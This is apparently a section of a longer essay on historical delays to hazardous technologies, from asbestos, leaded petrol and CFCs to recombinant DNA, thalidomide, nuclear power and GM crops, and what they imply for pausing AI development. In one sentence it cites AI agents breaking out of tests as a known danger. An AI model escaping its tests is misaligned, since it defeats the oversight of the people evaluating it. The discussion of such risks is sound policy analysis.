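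The harms of asbestos were recognised late partly because lung cancer appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure, and mesothelioma after about 40. By then, factories had usually reduced their dust, so each new finding described past conditions, and companies could say that present conditions were safe. Nobody could refute them for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

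Asbestos also stayed in use for economic reasons. Some American oil refineries used mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s, but asbestos producers formed cartels that hindered the spread of substitutes. Asbestos stayed cheap because its price did not include the cost of the harm it caused.

### Leaded petrol

People have known since antiquity that lead is poisonous. In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped the knocking in the company's new high-performance engine. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the average street would probably be free of lead, though "no actual experimental data has been taken".

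In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey plant died within days and 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. New York State banned leaded petrol. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925, where the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop very gradually, and that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, then stopped selling it while a committee of scientists investigated.

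A pause in sales of leaded petrol failed to establish that the fuel was harmful. In seven months, the committee studied 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers, when the fuel had been on sale for less than three years. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure and wider use might prove harmful, and urged the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed, the government did not do the research, and the industry paid for every study of the additive for the next 40 years. A six-month pause in AI training would be just as unlikely to reveal a harm that takes years to appear, unless somebody continued the research afterwards.

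The industry's leading expert, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the lead additive with others at the same plant, and later with farmers in a remote Mexican village. He found lead in all of them and concluded that it was natural and harmless. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this in 1965. He and his colleagues found that human activity had raised the amount of lead in people's bodies to about 600 times the pre-industrial level, so even Kehoe's "unexposed" farmers were contaminated. When everyone is exposed to a product, researchers have no unexposed group for comparison. Studies of AI in education will have the same difficulty if every pupil uses it.

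The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline in 1973, and manufacturers fought the order up to the Supreme Court. General Motors' commercial plans happened to help the regulators. The company, the largest carmaker, had decided to fit its cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so it now wanted unleaded fuel. The United States completed the phase-out in 1995.

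The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young American children were exposed to toxic levels of lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. In the late 1970s, 78 percent of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a level that lowers intelligence. By the early 1990s the figure was 4 percent. Researchers associated the decline in blood lead with an average gain of 5 to 6 IQ points, worth between $100 billion and $300 billion for each year's births. The removal of lead from petrol does not explain all of the decline, because manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and new house paint in the same period.

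### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also invented CFCs, which were stable and did not burn. According to The Conversation's *What are ozone depleting substances*, scientists thought CFCs were harmless in the atmosphere until 1974 and even used them to track air movement between hemispheres. That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) treats their warning as a model of hazard foresight because they predicted the damage from chemistry and others later verified it.

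Governments responded to CFCs much faster than they had to asbestos or lead. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences backed the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. According to Works in Progress' *How we fixed the ozone layer*, the United States, Canada and Norway banned CFC spray cans in 1978, after many consumers had already given them up. Farman and his colleagues reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to a worldwide phase-out.

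The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly. Chlorine from CFCs lingers for decades, and Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* reports that the ozone layer may not return to its former state until late this century. There is no death toll comparable to that of asbestos because the treaty prevented most of the damage. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

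| Product | What people knew when sales began | First credible warning | First effective restriction | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | Little about the danger | 1898 | 1998 ban (weak rules from 1931) | 100 |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | Lead was poisonous | 1922 | 1973 phase-down | 51 |
| CFCs (worldwide) | They seemed harmless | 1974 | 1987 treaty (some spray-can bans from 1978) | 13 |

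### What a delay would have achieved

These histories strongly support the claim that widespread use makes mistakes harder to correct. Asbestos is still in buildings, and lead is still in soil. Widespread use also gave manufacturers the money to sue regulators and control research, and people forgot the alternatives. An MIT engineer who began studying alcohol as a fuel in 1974 did not know that Midgley had promoted it in 1921.

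It is less clear that a delay before any warning would have helped. If manufacturers had waited ten years before selling CFCs, they would probably have learned nothing about ozone, because the relevant chemistry was decades away. Scientists also noticed the gases building up in the air only because people were releasing them. The European Environment Agency accepts that some of the costly consequences in its cases "could not have been" foreseen.

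Leaded petrol is different, since experts identified the danger before most drivers had used the fuel. A longer halt with independent research could have prevented most of the harm. Asbestos falls in between, because its first victims became ill from working with it, but experiments on rats gave grounds for suspicion by 1911, and researchers could have done them sooner.

The second of the four conditions, that extra time reduces the harm, therefore holds best when there is a specific warning to investigate. This supports slowing AI because of dangers that researchers have already described, such as agents that break out of tests. It gives much less support to the argument that unknown dangers will be discovered if everyone waits, because, as Wildavsky argued, finding them usually requires some use of the technology.

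Delaying leaded petrol would also have meant giving up fairly little. In 1933, US government tests found that petrol with 20 percent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, although alcohol cost more. Asbestos was harder to give up because it prevented fires. As late as 1967, the medical journal The Lancet wrote that it "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". The journal was badly wrong, but the lives saved were easier to see than cancers that had not yet appeared. With AI, last year's model can often serve as the substitute, so postponing a new one means forgoing only its improvements over the old one.

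The cases are also encouraging for countries considering acting alone. Germany cut the lead in its petrol in 1972 and again in 1976, well ahead of Britain, which had Europe's largest plant for lead additives. The cost to the German economy seems to have been insignificant, and carmakers with experience of catalytic converters gained an advantage. However, nobody expected restrictions on spray cans or petrol for family cars to cause a military defeat. Leaded fuel did have military value. A German memo found after the Second World War described the additive as essential to the country's methods of warfare. The Treasury Secretary's fear that China would pull ahead concerns that kind of advantage, and Germany's experience with family cars provides little evidence about it.

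### How often the alarm is false

Wildavsky and other critics of precaution believe that regulators often act on dangers that turn out not to exist. The agency's editors invited industry representatives to submit such cases for the 2001 volume, but found none they considered suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) then examined 88 cases, most of them from books and articles by critics of regulation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) presented the results in the agency's second volume.

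They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two tests. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later science had to give at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk was not real. To judge the science, they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national reviews, and finally for journal articles. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

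- 28 were real risks, including the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had dismissed.
- 32 were still undecided.
- 11 were alarms on which no regulator had acted.
- 7 looked harmless only because critics had considered too narrow a range of dangers.
- 6 were trade-offs, in which reducing one risk could increase another.
- 4 were false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner count 4 false alarms in 88 cases and conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But 4 in 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false, because only 32 of the cases were clearly settled as real or false. Of those 32, 4 were false, or one in eight. If all the undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 of 64, more than half. The 11 unregulated alarms include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no government restricted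 the vaccine, but an estimate of how often warnings are right should count it as false.

Even the figure of 28 is open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as real because, for example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but it counts in their favour that the critics who supplied the cases had every reason to choose convincing examples of false alarms, and many were still not false alarms.

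The four false alarms are weak evidence of the harm done by slowing a technology, because in two of them the US government rushed to act. In 1976 it vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after reports of a rare neurological disease among those vaccinated. In 1971 it had farmers plant extra maize against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. In the third case, the sweetener saccharin only had to carry a warning label.

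Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria, is the only case that resembles a long delay. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after studies found harm in animals, and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. There are no complete estimates of the harm caused by this caution, and better hygiene in food factories could have prevented some of the illnesses that irradiation would have prevented.

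## Technologies that were deliberately delayed

Researchers know more about four other delays than about the delay in approving irradiated food. Molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, the US Congress made new medicines much harder to approve in 1962, and governments in several countries have blocked nuclear power and genetically modified crops. In most of these cases people gave a reason for waiting, so researchers can check whether the reason was sound and what the delay achieved.

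### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to warn him that the combined DNA might end up in *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Berg put off the next experiments because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 other scientists had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and recombinant DNA, spliced together from different organisms, had become much easier to make.

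*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter to *Science*, asked scientists everywhere to hold off from experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and from those that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. They wanted the halt to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. To meet these conditions, they proposed experiments on the hazards, a federal advisory committee and an international meeting early the next year.

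About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those suspected of being more dangerous. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the letter calling for the moratorium but voted against the agreement. The moratorium had lasted seven months, and by all accounts everyone obeyed it.

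The scientists at Asilomar still had very little data on the hazards. The moratorium had given them time to agree on precautions, but most of the evidence that the work was safe came later, from experiments done under those precautions.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, standard laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

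Relaxing these rules took much longer than lifting the moratorium. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, thought it was clear within six months that the guidelines needed revision. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he wrote that they had been drafted without consulting enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. The NIH had also included no procedure for changing the rules. Hearings, an environmental impact statement and two lawsuits followed, and the guidelines stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

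The January 1979 version of the guidelines included a revision procedure, and the rules then changed quickly. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that in January 1980 the NIH relaxed the precautions for many experiments with the standard strain, which about 80 percent of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted research with that strain altogether.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years produced no documented hazard to public health. Berg thought the scientists had gained the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) adds that the precautions improved laboratory safety generally, since many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes. But Grace is unsure how much the precautions would have helped against a real danger, partly because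 the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists believed.

The harm from delaying recombinant DNA research is harder to measure. In 1978 a Harvard team had to do its work on the human insulin gene at a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, because the guidelines required P4 containment, the strictest level. The experiment failed. Genentech, a start-up, built its insulin genes from synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover, and produced human insulin that same year. The guidelines had slowed some scientists more than others for reasons that had little to do with danger.

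Molecular biologists could stop because their field was small and publicly funded. The NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a largely self-regulating profession whose members already judged one another's grant proposals. The letter's signatories included many of the field's leaders, so scientists who ignored them risked their reputations as well as their grants. The halt also covered only some experiments, and scientists knew that Congress might impose stricter limits. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, though none became law.

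Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, so commercial interest already existed. But few companies had much money at stake yet. Berg doubted that the Asilomar method would work for later disputes, in which economic interests were stronger and opponents disagreed about ethics.

### Thalidomide and the drug lag

In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received an application to sell thalidomide. Doctors in more than 20 countries were already prescribing it as a sedative. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and Kelsey kept objecting despite constant pressure from the company. She thought the evidence of the drug's safety was inadequate, as the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* explains, though she did not know that it caused birth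 defects. The delay had lasted 14 months when, in November 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe deformities in babies.

Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, but only an estimated 17 in the United States, where regulators delayed its approval. The drug still reached American patients because, as Seidman notes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Some 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant.

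Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is probably the best example of a delay that worked. American patients waited 14 months for a sedative they could do without, and perhaps thousands of children escaped death or disability. However, the delay ended with the right decision because other countries had not waited, and the evidence came from patients in Germany and Australia. If every regulator had done what Kelsey did, the company would have had to discover the danger through better testing, and tests on pregnant animals were not yet routine.

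The thalidomide scandal helped Congress pass the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over trials on people, and removed its deadline for deciding on new drugs. The effectiveness requirement came from earlier hearings on doctors and patients wasting money on drugs that didn't live up to their advertising. It had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative.

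The burden on drug companies grew over several decades. Parke-Davis needed a 27-page report to bring one product to market in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank.

Critics called the result a "drug lag". *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) was the first major attempt to measure it. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

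To find out how much of this fall the law had caused, Peltzman built a model of what would have happened without it. He assumed that companies want to have a certain number of drug formulas available, *D*, which depends on the size of the market for drugs and for doctors' services. If *N* is the number they already have, they introduce

*k* × (*D* − *N*)

new ones each year, where *k* is the share of the gap that they close in a year. Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated *k* at about two-thirds. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The real number was lower by 25 on average, and he concluded that the amendments explained the entire fall.

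To judge whether the missing drugs would have been useful, Peltzman compared demand for new drugs just after their launch with demand four years later. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors, demand should have fallen as they learned how well the drugs worked, but it hardly did. He estimated that the amendments saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. But patients lost $300 million to $400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss of $250 million to $350 million was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

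The FDA and Senator Gaylord Nelson attacked Peltzman's findings at hearings in 1973. The FDA pointed out that the decline had begun before the amendments. The number of new drugs had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before they passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that earlier drop, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data, which is a weak basis for estimating what would have happened over the next eight without the amendments. The FDA also said that the flow of important drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the FDA's choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a significant change.

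Nelson named a drug that doctors often prescribed even though most experts thought it should hardly be used. Peltzman's estimate of waste depends on doctors learning from experience, and Seidman doubts that they learn much without large controlled trials. If they don't, steady demand for a drug isn't evidence that it works, and the law may have saved patients much more than $100 million.

The size of the fall can be checked against Britain, where the rules changed less. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a drop of 54 percent relative to Britain. Peltzman's model implies a drop of 66 percent for 1966–71. He argued that the British comparison understates the effect because British companies also wanted to sell in the United States and had to meet its rules. By either estimate, the law probably caused a large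 part of the decline.

Whether patients suffered is a separate question. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being cautious. When Nelson demanded examples at the hearings, Peltzman mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs that British doctors could prescribe to some patients who could not tolerate the alternative available in the United States. Practolol turned out to be a poor example, because its maker withdrew the tablets from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s after they damaged some patients' eyes and caused scarring in the abdomen.

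But Wardell was right that the FDA had been too slow in places. It approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, and its staff told Seidman that a single official had been able to block them. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing. The FDA's commissioner partly blamed Congress. He said committees had often held hearings to criticise a drug's approval, but he could not find any hearing into a failure to approve one. Unlike patients injured by a bad drug, who can testify, those who die for lack of a good one usually never know it existed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target times for its decisions, which became much faster.

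### Nuclear power

The halt in American reactor construction had several causes. In the 1970s power companies found that demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, while interest rates and building costs rose. They cancelled more than a hundred reactors. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, regulators imposed stricter safety rules, and construction took even longer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012.

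A 1976 California law forbids new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to permanently dispose of their waste. The government still has no permanent site for used reactor fuel.

Fossil fuels supplied much of the electricity that the unbuilt reactors would have produced. Peter Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, estimated that up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide could have been avoided by 2015 if nuclear construction had kept accelerating and costs had kept falling at their early rates, which is a very generous assumption. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, made a more certain estimate, attributing about 460,000 deaths among Americans aged 65 and over between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal plants. More reactors would have prevented some of these deaths, but so would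 filters on the chimneys, and only part of the halt in nuclear construction was due to caution about safety.

Germany's decision is easier to assess because the government closed working reactors. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium and took the oldest plants off the grid. A commission of reactor experts reviewed the plants during the moratorium and found no need for immediate closures. A separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and parliament voted to do so that June. emLab's *Out of phase* notes that the government closed about half of the country's nuclear capacity in 2011. The last three plants shut in April 2023.

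*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used data on power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. It found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power, at a social cost of about $12 billion a year. More than 70 percent of this came from 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution (abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives*, 2020). That is nearly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value that economists place on a life. The journal version (2022) gives a lower estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

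In return, Germany reduced the risk of an accident and produced less nuclear waste. Jarvis and his co-authors found that even the highest estimates of these savings were far below $12 billion a year. If an accident would cost a trillion euros (an invented figure), the closures would pay for themselves only if the plants would otherwise have had one at least once every 125 to 330 years. Someone who expects accidents that often, or thinks they would cost much more, could still defend the policy.

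Germany's coal policy is also partly to blame for the deaths. The government could have closed the dirtiest coal plants first and accepted higher prices or more imports. But Germany used a lot of coal, and anyone who proposes a delay has to consider what people will actually use in the meantime.

### Genetically modified crops

European Union governments stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops after October 1998, although the EU never formally adopted a moratorium. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain.

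These governments had little evidence that the crops were harmful. An American laboratory study had just reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch caterpillars, though later field research found the risk to the butterflies negligible. Distrust of officials probably mattered more. In 1996 the British government had admitted, after years of reassurance, that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people.

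The EU adopted its labelling and tracing rules in 2003 and approved a GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004, ending a delay of more than five and a half years. The labels let shoppers avoid GM food. There is no sign that the delay prevented any illness. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 EU-funded research projects and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones.

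American farm groups put their lost maize sales at about $300 million a year. Countries that exported food to Europe also had a reason to avoid GM crops. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a severe food shortage, partly out of fear for its people's health and its exports. Meeting the condition did little for European farmers who wanted to grow GM crops. For years afterwards, almost the only GM crop they planted was one type of maize that the EU had approved before the moratorium, and a 2015 law allowed governments to ban GM crops without showing that they were dangerous.

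The case that delay caused harm is much stronger for Golden Rice. Scientists genetically engineered the rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer published the first version in 2000. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow it commercially, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

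In 2014, the agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated the harm to India from the delay in introducing Golden Rice. They reasoned that a government may sensibly postpone an irreversible decision if it expects to learn more. They calculated that the perceived costs of Golden Rice would have to be at least about $199 million a year to justify such a long wait, and took this figure as a measure of the opponents' power. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* publicised their estimate that India had lost 1,424,000 life years since 2002 because of the delay.

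The estimate has several weaknesses:

- The count begins in 2002, but the first version contained little beta-carotene. The much richer version on which later breeding relied appeared only in 2005.
- The rice had technical problems. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied rice farming in the Philippines, argued in 2016 that it was late mainly because breeders had not yet produced varieties that yielded as well as ordinary ones.
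- The benefit depends on how much of the rice people would eat. Earlier projections for India ranged from less than a tenth of the disease burden from vitamin A deficiency to more than half.
- Governments could also have prevented some of the harm with vitamin capsules, which are cheap.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) maintained in *Golden Rice*, their reply to critics, that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars. They have a point even about the technical problems, because regulators approve a particular insertion of genes into the plant. When the first choice lowered yields, the breeders had to go back to another and repeat years of work. Regulation and opposition very likely led to deaths. But the figure of 1.4 million life years is better read as the loss from not having a successful Golden Rice, and caution explains only part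 of why it was missing.

### Did an exit rule help?

| Delay | Reason | Exit rule | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Possible new diseases | Better knowledge or containment, with a meeting early the next year | Agreed precautions, public trust | Seven months without some experiments |
| NIH guidelines, from 1976 | The same | None until the revision procedure of 1979 | Safer laboratories | Slower research, no overall estimate |
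| Thalidomide, 1960–61 | Weak evidence of safety | Adequate evidence from the company | Perhaps thousands of children spared | A sedative 14 months late |
| US drug amendments, from 1962 | Unsafe and ineffective drugs | Proof for each drug, but no deadline for the FDA | Better trials, less waste | $250–350 million a year net, disputed |
| German nuclear exit, from 2011 | Fear of accidents | None after the first three months | Less accident risk and waste | €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths |
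| EU halt on GM crops, 1998–2004 | Distrust, possible harm | Labelling and tracing rules | Choice for shoppers | Lost trade, fewer crops for farmers |
| Golden Rice, from 2000 | General caution about GM crops | Approval in each country, with no common deadline | No known harm avoided | Up to 1.4 million life years in India, disputed |

Delays with a stated exit condition tended to end sooner, and the most convincing evidence comes from changes within a single case. Biologists lifted a moratorium tied to a meeting after seven months. The same biologists, still worried about the same bacteria, were then stuck for two and a half years with guidelines that had no revision procedure. Once they had a procedure, they removed most of the rules within three years. Similarly, the FDA became slower after Congress removed its deadline and faster after the agency accepted new ones.

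Setting a condition for ending a delay is not enough, though. California's condition is clear, but the companies that want to build reactors cannot meet it, because only the federal government can approve a disposal method. Germany set a date and commissioned a safety review, then closed its plants anyway. These cases partly support the fear that a pause in AI would never end. The delays that ended well had a condition that someone involved could meet and a point at which someone had to decide.

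The moratorium's short length also doesn't show that it ended well. It lasted seven months and looks wise because recombinant DNA turned out to be safe. If one of the postponed experiments had later started an epidemic, historians would probably describe Asilomar as the meeting where scientists gave in too early. People may also find it easier to agree on an exit condition when a problem is small and well defined, and the delay would probably be short in that case even without one.

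These four cases cannot show how often delay is worthwhile, because they are famous ones, three of them partly because critics think the caution was excessive. The European Environment Agency's collection was also selective, since it contained only hazards that proved real. Successful delays are also hard to recognise. Kelsey's delay of thalidomide is famous because other countries sold the drug and discovered that it caused birth defects. If the whole world delays a technology and avoids a disaster, people may never learn that the disaster would have happened, and will see only the benefits they lost by waiting.

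## How far historical cases carry over to AI

Arguing from past technologies to AI takes three steps. People first choose a reference class, the group of past cases they think AI belongs with. They then count the outcomes of those cases, and finally adjust the result for the ways AI differs. Disputes about precedent are mostly about the first step, because the choice of class alone can determine the answer.

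### Choosing the comparison

Suppose a company has finished a new frontier model, and its board must decide whether to test it for another year before release. The decision depends on what the board thinks AI resembles:

| AI belongs with | How past cases turned out | What the board should do | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer software | Most faults were small, and an update fixed them | Release now and repair later | An update cannot undo a cyberattack |
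| Drugs | About nine in ten that entered human trials never won approval | Wait for proof of safety and benefit | A drug has a few uses, a model has thousands |
| Nuclear weapons | About ten states built them, and one used two in 1945 | Never release it, and let governments decide who may hold it | A bomb is no help with homework or tax returns |

Each comparison is partly right. AI is software, its medical advice can injure people as a bad drug can, and some models can help attackers. It might be better for the board to compare particular uses, treating a homework helper as software and a tool for finding security flaws as closer to a weapon. But the same model may serve both uses, so this works only if the company can reliably block the dangerous use.

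Putting numbers on the comparison does not remove the problem. A well-known formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next case will end badly as

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

where *n* is the number of past cases and *k* the number that ended badly. Someone who counts 100 major technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, gets 1 in 102 for AI. Someone who counts only machines that can outthink people has no past cases at all, and gets 1 in 2. Both know the same facts about AI and differ only in the class they chose.

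Whether a past case carries over to AI depends on why it turned out as it did and whether AI shares the cause. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA held partly because one public agency funded most of the research. Private investors fund most frontier AI, so that part of the precedent does not carry over, even though scientists in both fields raised concerns.

### Technologies that people chose not to build

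Many people assume that somebody will build any useful technology sooner or later, whatever governments decide. Three researchers have collected cases against this view.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that governments and companies delayed or dropped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons. Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict. He also thinks his list is too short, because weapons that nobody built get little attention, and people later assume they could never have worked.

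The cases on Maas's list vary widely. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and bureaucratic infighting held up India's nuclear weapons. Both cases show that a technology can be delayed, but neither delay was for the sake of safety. Maas finds only a few cases in which people stopped because of risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

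Nuclear weapons are the most informative case, because historians can count nearly all the attempts. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 programmes, and only about ten produced a bomb. Some governments that gave up, such as South Korea and Taiwan, did so under American pressure. However, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all succeeded by 1964. This record gives some reason to expect restraint from countries that are behind in AI, but much less reason to expect it from the United States and China.

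Maas does not expect restraint to be easy with AI. Technologies were easier to abandon when they took a long time to develop and earned nothing during that time, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He thinks these features are weaker in AI or missing.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who also wrote the Asilomar study, goes further than Maas and argues that restraint is ordinary. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. Genetically altering humans might make a country more competitive, but hardly anyone attempts it, even without a treaty, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Grace infers that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought",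 and her first guess is that people should probably try to slow some AI research.

Grace uses penicillin as one of her examples. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay shows that a valuable idea can attract little effort while few people see its value. Companies now see enormous value in AI and have invested heavily in it, so the incentive to develop it is much stronger. Human cloning supports Grace's case better because people knew about it and refused to pursue it, though no company was counting on it for most of its revenue.

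In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, who investigated similar cases, used American nuclear power to argue that a society could do well after stopping a major technology. Regulation stifled the industry, and for 45 years after 1978 the country opened no newly planned reactors, but the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned of this halt in advance might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. Heninger thinks a long halt to AI could be just as uneventful. Altman, by contrast, had said that people must either make advanced AI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit", and other writers feared that only a global police state could enforce a long halt. Most of Heninger's evidence concerns halts of about 50 years, and he admits that it is much less informative about halts of 1,000 years.

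The nuclear case shows that a rich country can survive without more of a promising technology. But the halt may have done considerable harm, given the deaths from coal smoke. Demand for new plants was already weak, so the case does not show that regulators could have stopped a booming industry. A country that built fewer reactors than its rivals also had little reason to fear military defeat, which is the main fear about halting AI.

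Heninger also argued that preventing an invention is easier than stopping its spread. Innovation in most fields happens in a few places, while a finished design is easy to copy. If he is right, a limit on training could last longer than a limit on release, because nobody can recall a model once its files are on thousands of computers.

### Alarms that proved wrong

People who oppose slowing AI often recall earlier fears that now look silly. In *Don't Panic*, a paper for the free-market think tank the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Higgins (2026) argues that fears of technology destroying jobs are usually misplaced. A century and a half ago most people worked on farms, and modern methods removed most of that work without causing widespread unemployment. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of an AI catastrophe to old fears about coffee.

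The blogger algon33 replies that "the doomers were right" about many of the losses. Coffee houses did become meeting places for revolutionaries, books did reduce the need to memorise epic poems, and machines did put textile workers out of work. The blogger still thinks the benefits were larger. Some of the claimed losses come with no data, such as television ruining people's ability to read complex works. But the textile example is well supported, since the wages of English handloom weavers fell by more than half between 1805 and the 1830s.

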